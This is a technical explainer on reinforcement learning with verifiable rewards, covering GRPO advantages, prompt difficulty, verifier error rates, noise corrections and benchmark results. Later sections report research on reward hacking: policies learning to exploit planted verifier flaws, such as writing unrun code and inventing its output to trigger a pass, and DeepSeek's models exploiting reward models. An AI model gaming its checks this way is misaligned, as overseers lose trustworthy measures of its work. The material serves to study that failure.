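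All of these checks can produce false positives (wrong answers that pass) and false negatives (correct answers that fail). Suppose the stored answer to a problem is 1/3 and the model writes 12/36. A matcher that compares the two as text rejects the answer, which is a false negative. Simplifying fractions before the comparison fixes this case, but a more lenient matcher can also accept wrong answers. For example, if it looks for the right number anywhere in the last line, it will pass a response that lists four candidates as long as one of them is correct.

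Test suites can produce false positives. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might wrongly start its running maximum at zero. It would pass tests on [3, 1, 2], [5] and [0, 4], but return 0 for [−3, −1]. Test suites can also produce false negatives, such as when a task has several valid outputs but the test accepts only one. *Rate or Fate?* points out that both problems are likely to get worse on harder programming tasks, where tests are sparser and more often written by models.

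The two error rates have different denominators:

$$\delta_{FP} = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \delta_{FN} = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{correct}).$$

A low false positive rate can therefore be misleading on hard tasks. If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct and the check accepts 45 of them along with 19 of the 950 wrong ones, the false positive rate is only 2%, but 30% of the passing answers are wrong.

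### How GRPO turns verdicts into an update

Most recent work on RLVR trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. The older algorithm, PPO, needs a value model, a further network usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will get. GRPO does without the value model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and using their average reward as the prediction. With a pass-or-fail check, one round works as follows:

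1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers to a prompt.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from the answer's reward and divides the result by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

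4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

If one of eight answers passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} = 0.33$. The successful answer has an advantage of $0.875/0.33 = 2.65$, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The advantages add up to zero, so the one success counts as much as the seven failures combined. If seven of the eight pass, each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure has an advantage of −2.65.

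Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Training can separate the useful steps from the useless ones only over many answers, some with the detour and some without.

Clipping and the KL penalty used in RLHF both limit how much each update changes the model. Clipping matters when several updates reuse the same batch of answers. It removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio since sampling.

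*DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong, then used the model's scores, rather than the rule's results, as the rewards in GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* dropped reward models on reasoning tasks because DeepSeek had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

### Rare successes

A group teaches the policy nothing if all its answers fail or all of them pass, because every advantage is then zero. For a prompt with success rate $\rho$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

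$$1 - \rho^G - (1-\rho)^G.$$

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls this the prompt's learnability. In groups of eight, it is 99% at a success rate of 50% but only 34% at 5%. The other 66% of groups at that rate contain no success at all. Larger groups help, up to a point:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with both outcomes | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
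| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

With an accurate check, the main statistical problem is therefore variance. Estimating a success rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes 100 answers when the rate is 50% and 9,900 when it is 1%. Each verdict also carries less information on average when the outcome is predictable: 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. More sampling reduces the variance, unlike a judge's bias, but hard prompts can require a very large number of samples.

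If a model's success rate is exactly zero, no amount of sampling helps. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that training on a model's own correct answers requires a model that already produces some, and that no refinement of the algorithm can remove this requirement. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* has the same limit. Whether RLVR can add new abilities is a separate dispute.

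But a prompt with no successes so far may still be solvable. A policy with a 20% success rate fails eight times in a row 17% of the time. Training on other prompts can also raise the success rate on this one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 prompts on which none of the model's first eight answers was correct. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes came from repeated sampling, since each new round gave the model eight more chances. The method also based its rewards on the model's own answers instead of a reference, so the result is weak evidence of how fast ordinary RLVR would start solving such prompts.

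### What GRPO maximises

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, because the standard deviation differs between prompts. Davis and Recht worked out the consequence, as did Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) independently in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

Plain policy gradient maximises the average success rate. Its update for one prompt follows

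$$\nabla\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $\rho$ changes nothing on average, because probabilities always sum to one and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own answers is therefore zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which for a pass-or-fail reward is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ in a large group. The average update becomes

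$$\frac{\nabla\rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \nabla\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}\,\big],$$

since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$ is $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. GRPO thus maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$ over prompts, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Statisticians know this function as the transformation that gives an estimated proportion roughly the same standard error whatever its true value.

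A third option is to maximise the average of $\log\rho$, as ordinary maximum likelihood does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates this by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one success in eight, the advantages are then 7 for the success and −1 for each failure.

The three objectives weight the same improvement differently. Under plain policy gradient, a rise in success rate from 5% to 10% on one prompt counts the same as a rise from 50% to 55% on another. Under GRPO, the rise on the harder prompt counts 1.9 times as much, and under $\log\rho$ it counts 7.3 times as much.

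In small groups, these differences shrink because most groups on hard prompts are uniform. The table gives the weight each method puts on $\nabla\rho$, in the limit of a very large group and on average in groups of eight.

| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, large group | GRPO, group of 8 | $\log\rho$, large group | $\log\rho$, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 6.8 |
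| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With groups of eight answers, GRPO gives modest extra weight to hard prompts and the same extra weight to prompts the policy almost always answers correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the extra weight on easy prompts may make the policy's answers less varied.

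A higher weight also doesn't mean that hard prompts dominate training, because $\nabla\rho$ is small when successes are rare. When an update shifts the log-odds of success on a prompt, the success rate changes in proportion to $\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate but only about 0.05 at 5%. With the large-group weights, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is about a fifth as large for a 5% prompt as for a 50% prompt under plain policy gradient, 44% as large under GRPO, and 1.9 times as large under $\log\rho$. GRPO still puts more emphasis on prompts of middling difficulty, but less than plain policy gradient does.

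Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. With a single question, all the objectives have the same optimum, and a sufficiently flexible policy would maximise all of them by always answering correctly. Davis and Recht compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

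Real training stops long before that optimum, so the weights can still matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained two small Qwen3 models for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. The $\log\rho$ method matched or beat GRPO on all four tests. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, the $\log\rho$ method needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result. In a maze task with a tiny model, the $\log\rho$ method with four attempts per maze did better than plain policy gradient with 128.

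In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a survey of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that $\log\rho$ can beat GRPO when many prompts start out very hard. They list the statistical efficiency of the different objectives as an open question. But the extra weight $\log\rho$ puts on rare passes also amplifies false positives, which make up a larger share of the passes on hard prompts.

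### Practical choices

**Prompt difficulty.** Prompts that the policy sometimes solves give the most signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training on a full set of maths prompts with training on subsets chosen by how often the model solved them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the medium subset raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.6, while training only on the hard subset lowered it by 11.2 points. For two other models, the medium subset raised the score by about half a point, a gain that a different random seed might erase. Training only on the hard subset lowered the score by 5.8 points for one of those models and 1.1 for the other.

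Since success rates change during training, a fixed selection of prompts soon becomes outdated. *MaPP* (2026) describes methods that keep a running estimate for every prompt, starting from a prior and updating it with each group's results. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, one pass in eight attempts gives an estimate of $(1+1)/(8+2) = 20\%$. The prior keeps the training program from dropping a prompt after one bad group.

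**Group size.** *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Larger groups bring the weights closer to their intended values, but at a fixed total budget they do not produce more successes. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, 64 answers contain 3.2 successes on average, whether they form one group or eight. For the $\log\rho$ objective, *SERA* (2026) gives the fraction of the intended weight that a prompt gets with $N$ answers as $1-(1-\rho)^{N-1}$. Reaching 90% takes five answers at a success rate of 50% and 46 at 5%. *SERA* therefore moves part of the sampling budget from easy prompts to hard ones.

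**Uniform groups.** Many training programs discard groups in which all answers pass or all fail, and keep sampling until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) builds this rule into its objective, and the open model report *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a more efficient version called active sampling. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the reward update, so discarding them does not change its average direction. Discarding them keeps the amount of signal in each batch steady but requires extra sampling. At a 5% success rate, it takes about three groups of eight answers to get one with both passes and failures.

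**Dividing by the standard deviation.** *Olmo 3* does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, without this division, GRPO maximises the plain success rate, apart from a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes the opposite change, putting more weight on hard prompts than GRPO does. Dropping the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages shrink nearly threefold when one answer in eight passes, so a difference in results could come partly from what amounts to a lower learning rate.

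**Partial credit.** Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes makes it rarer for every program in a group to get the same reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each reasoning step worked better than scoring only the whole answer, though the step scores came from a trained model. But partial credit changes the goal, because it can reward a program whose method handles the easy cases but can never handle the rest. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in a group of eight passes a tenth of the tests and the others pass none, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had passed them all.

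DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero, its first model trained this way, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, and gave this reward the same weight as correctness. Once every answer in a group follows the format, this reward cancels out. *Reasoning Curriculum* left out format rewards because they can discourage exploration.

*DeepSeekMath* gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* lowered it to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Olmo 3*, *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) removed the penalty to let the policy explore more freely, and *Olmo 3* reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

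In RLHF, the KL penalty mainly protects against errors in the reward model, so an accurate check reduces the need for it. Weights this small would also do little to stop a policy from learning to pass. If a policy gives only passing answers but keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among them, its KL from the reference is $\log(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reference policy's success rate. At a 5% success rate, the KL is about 3, so a weight of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.12, while the expected reward rises by 0.95.

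The KL penalty can still discourage changes that aren't needed to pass the check. R1-Zero was trained with almost no KL penalty, and its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was often hard to read.

### Results

The table shows models' scores, in per cent, just before and after training on correctness rewards. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and AIME is a demanding American school competition.

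| Model | Starting point | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B (2024) | Instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| | | MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2024) | Preference-tuned | MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B (2024) | Preference-tuned | MATH | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Pretrained only | AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (2026) | Pretrained only | GSM8K | 73.9 | 90.2 |
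| | | MATH | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| | | AIME 2026 | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Tulu 3 used PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Its gains were small, particularly in the larger model, whose average over all tests rose from 75.9 to 76.0. Adding a reward model's scores to the automatic checks made the results noisier. Both models had already been through supervised and preference training, so they had less left to gain than a pretrained model.

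R1-Zero showed what the method could achieve with a large pretrained model and much more computation. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised its AIME score further, to 86.7%.

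The reward alone doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. The paper's first version gave a final score of 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) still quotes. With either figure, the rise is far too large to be chance, even on a competition with only 30 questions a year.

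DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to make the model's output readable and the model more generally useful. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, trained it by reinforcement learning on automatic checks, fine-tuned it again on a broader dataset, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checks and reward models. In both rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language, which slightly lowered its performance.

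| Test | After first fine-tuning | After training on checks | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged preference) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Training on automatic checks added 15 points on AIME but almost nothing on instruction following. The final stage added less than two points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. These comparisons are cleaner than R1-Zero against R1 because each covers only one stage of training. They suggest that training on checks mainly improves the skills the checks measure, although programming also improved markedly in the final stage.

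AI labels supplied much of the reward in that stage. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with clear preferences, balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on them. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. Since an AI judge also scores AlpacaEval, some of the 25-point gain may reflect biases that the two judges share.

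Few frontier developers have disclosed their reward rules, group sizes and stage-by-stage scores in this much detail. Epoch AI's interviews show how much work goes into graders elsewhere in the industry, but measuring the graders' effect would require scores from before and after training. Open experiments on smaller models provide some of this missing information.

The Qwen3-4B figures come from one of these experiments, *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which used standard GRPO as a baseline. With GRPO, the model gained 16 points on grade-school problems and 10 on MATH, but less than half a point on AIME 2026, where it had started below 8%. This pattern is consistent with a model learning little from problems it rarely solves, though it could also reflect how closely the training prompts resembled each test. Training with the paper's own method,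 which generates and verifies new hard problems, raised the model's AIME 2026 score to 12.9%.

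## How errors in the check change what is learned

When correct answers are rare, even a low false positive rate leaves many wrong answers among those that pass. If 5% of a policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and 5% of the wrong ones, 49% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Yet this verifier looks excellent by a standard measure, Youden's J, which is the acceptance rate on correct answers minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones:

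$$J = (1-\delta_{FN}) - \delta_{FP} = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}.$$

Here J is 0.95. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0.

What the policy learns from these rewards depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If they are random, any given wrong answer fails 95% of the time, so the policy learns to prefer correct answers. If the same wrong answers pass every time, a policy that learns to give only passing answers, without changing their relative probabilities, will have a measured success rate of 100% but be right 51% of the time.

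### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* works out the random case for GRPO. A correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\delta_{FN}$ and a wrong one $\delta_{FP}$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from both, which leaves their difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large group, the gap between their average advantages is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \delta_{FP} + J\rho,$$

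where $\rho$ is the true success rate and $q$ is the share of answers that pass. In the example, an exact verifier would give a gap of 4.6, and the false positives reduce it to 3.2. A correct answer has an average advantage of 3.04 and a wrong one −0.16. Wrong answers collect almost half of the reward, but there are 19 times as many of them, so each one gets little on average.

If all correct answers form one class and all wrong answers another, the success rate changes at the speed

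$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[\rho(1-\rho)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. With a positive J, the success rate rises towards 100%. At zero it drifts, and below zero, where the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, it falls towards 0%. *Rate or Fate?* concludes that as long as J is positive, random errors change the rate of learning but not where it ends.

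The paper's rule of thumb is that halving J doubles the number of training steps. This underestimates the increase when successes are rare, because false positives also increase $\sigma$. In every row of the table below, the verifier accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.95.

| Success rate | Wrong answers among those rewarded | Gap with an exact verifier | Gap with 5% false positives | Learning speed relative to an exact verifier |
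|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 17% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.6 | 3.2 | 70% |
| 1% | 83% | 10.1 | 4.0 | 40% |

False positives also add variance in small groups. With an exact verifier, a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on the policy. With 5% false positives, a third of such groups contain at least one wrong answer that passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success would. These random errors cancel out over many groups, but each one first moves the policy in an arbitrary direction.

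To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the full test suites' verdicts as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
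|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores were still well apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

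At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the formula for the gap suggests why. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap is 1.6 with 70% false negatives but only 0.7 with 70% false positives. The order reverses above a success rate of 50%. At 90%, the gap is 0.7 with false negatives and 1.8 with false positives. This reversal may explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found the opposite, with false negatives lowering accuracy faster. It trained two even smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, whose grade-school maths problems are easier than the Python problems, so the models may have spent more of their training above a 50% success rate.

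Which error rate is higher also depends on the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

With a KL penalty, verifier errors that would otherwise only slow learning can also worsen the final result. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\tau}$, so halving J has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight $\tau$. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time and $\tau = 0.2$, the optimal policy is right 89% of the time with an exact verifier, but only 39% of the time at a J of 0.5. At *DeepSeekMath*'s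 penalty weight of 0.04, both figures exceed 99.9%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors also strictly lower the success rate at which training settles when GRPO keeps its division, for any positive penalty.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction of this kind, which El Mansouri and colleagues take from earlier work on classifiers trained with wrong labels. It replaces the verdict $r$ with

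$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta_{FP}}{1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}}.$$

For a correct answer, the average of $r$ is $1-\delta_{FN}$, so the average of $\hat r$ is $(1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP})/J = 1$. For a wrong answer, the average of $r$ is $\delta_{FP}$, so the average of $\hat r$ is 0. For example, with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, $\hat r$ is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a failure. A correct answer passes 70% of the time and averages $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1$. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time and averages $0.2 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$.

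The correction multiplies the variance of the reward by $1/J^2$, which is a factor of 4 in this example and 100 when $J$ is 0.1.

Standard GRPO also cancels this correction completely. The correction applies the same subtraction and division to every reward, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division by the standard deviation or divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that an exact verifier would have produced.

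Without the division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. If error rates are the same for all prompts, this amounts to a higher learning rate and a relatively weaker KL penalty. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* likewise describes Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The average update already pointed in the right direction, so a developer could get much the same effect by adjusting the training settings.

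This makes the reported gains hard to interpret. On GSM8K, with a reward model as the verifier, the correction without the division raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. But in a test with randomly flipped rewards, the same model reached 71.0% with the correction and 65.7% when trained on exact rewards. A correction can't recover more information than an exact verifier provides, so something else about the training must have helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect. Larger effective updates could also explain it.

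The results for standard GRPO give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. With one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the version of the correction that GRPO cancels out, and 79.1% with the adjusted standard deviation. The first two settings should produce identical updates, so the 3.7-point difference between them is probably chance, and it is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full correction.

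The error rates have to be estimated from labelled answers. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 1,494 GSM8K problems and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers in correct solutions. Their theorem guarantees an estimate of J within about 0.11 with 95% confidence, and an ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.05 for the noisier of their two reward models. Sampling error therefore matters less than the choice of answers, because a policy's own mistakes may look more plausible than a correct solution with altered numbers, and the verifier may then accept them more often.

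Error rates also vary between prompts and over time. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. With a 17% rejection rate, J can't exceed 0.17, whatever the initial estimate was.

Cai and colleagues offer a second method that needs only the false negative rate. It weights passing and failing answers so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with an exact verifier. For example, weights of $\delta_{FN}$ for a pass and $\delta_{FN}-1$ for a failure average to 0 for correct answers and to $-J$ for wrong ones. The false positive rate affects only the size of the update. To estimate the false negative rate during training, they have a small language model recheck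 some of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers deliberately added false negatives tied to formatting, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

### Errors that a policy can learn

The theory of random errors assumes that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* drops this assumption in a controlled experiment. The models add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact verifier can track true performance throughout. With the exact verifier, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B went from success rates of about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier's verdicts.

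| Planted error | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Randomly accepts 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejects 20% or 50% of correct ones | Mostly delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common maths-formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within a set distance of the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
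| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did limited harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, almost no answer passed at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the policy can't avoid the errors and gets no signal on that type.

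Systematic false positives were worse. When the check passed near misses, the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly all the answers in each group then had the same reward, and learning stopped.

*Checking the Checkers* reports final success rates of 85.6% with the exact verifier, 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with the trigger word "python". Both words changed the policy's answers beyond adding the word itself. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output, because it could not run the code.

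*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* explains the difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of sampled answers that contain it, and let $A^*$ be the advantage each answer would have under an exact verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

At a success rate of 20%, a correct answer has a true advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the answers containing "Certainly" are correct, the conditional advantage of that trigger is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If only 5% of the answers containing "python" are correct, its conditional advantage is about −0.38. Rewarding "Certainly" therefore promotes a habit that is more common in correct answers, whereas rewarding "python" promotes one that is more common in wrong answers.

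The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training.

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at the start | The trigger spreads along with correct answers, and training reaches a plateau | The trigger fades and does little harm |

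A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a worse final policy. In one test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct sum. Halving this range, so that the verifier accepted errors on one side only, lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse final performance, especially for OLMo. A policy that is unsure of the exact sum is most likely to pass if it aims for the middle of the accepted range. The middle of the two-sided range is the correct sum, but if the verifier accepts only answers from the correct sum to 10% above it, the middle is 5% too high, and training teaches the policy to overestimate.

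Using the exact verifier for some training steps helped, but how often it had to run depended on the error. Running it once every 10 steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that frequency, and the exact verifier had to run every second step to prevent it. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so every answer passed the faulty verifier and the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact one.

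These errors were artificial and easy to find, and the task was narrow. The experiment shows that a low error rate does not guarantee safety, but it does not show how often real verifiers contain errors this easy to exploit.

### How much error can training tolerate?

Published findings on how much these errors matter range from a great deal to very little. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards on maths tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% accuracy, compared with 75% when every reward was correct. The theory also predicts learning here, because J is 0.2, but with a larger delay than they found.

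Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found something similar for code. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With up to 20% of the rewards flipped, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors, and with 30% flipped it was 2 points lower. They did only a few runs, so the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly 3 points at 20%. With 40% or more flipped, performance dropped substantially.

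The flips in this experiment were mild because each one reversed the verdicts on every answer in a group at once. A full reversal turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so at a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. If every answer in the group is wrong, a reversal makes them all pass, and the policy still learns nothing from the group. But if each verdict can flip separately with 10% probability, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one false success. The best score was 90.0% without errors, 89.1% with 10% whole-group flips, and 86.4% with 10% separate flips. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs with separate flips, but GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed a similar difference.

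*Checking the Checkers* reports that Lv and colleagues also reversed the rewards for whole questions, although they trained with PPO. Their model may have needed little information from the reward. When they rewarded stock reasoning phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answer, it still peaked above 70%. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

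*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) links such differences to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, while the Llama models in the comparison had been trained for general instruction following. After further pretraining on maths, Llama behaved more like Qwen during reinforcement learning. This limits what can be concluded from the literature about tolerance in general, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in *Checking the Checkers* use a Qwen model.

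*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the claims that training tolerates wrong reference answers. It re-examined a maths dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong labels. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a matcher had marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, then had a matcher and a GPT-5 judge compare them with the labels. They removed 16.4% of the data because the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original matcher had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

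Trained on the remaining 12,769 labels, all of them wrong, the same model ended 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, including the false-negative correction from Cai and colleagues, and none did clearly better than ordinary GRPO.

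A wrong label causes more trouble than a random flip because it always rejects the correct answer and always accepts a particular wrong one. If 30% of the policy's wrong answers match the label, J for that question is −0.3. The average J over the dataset may still be positive, since the other questions have correct labels, but the policy gets steadily worse on this one. A correction that uses a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset can't fix this.

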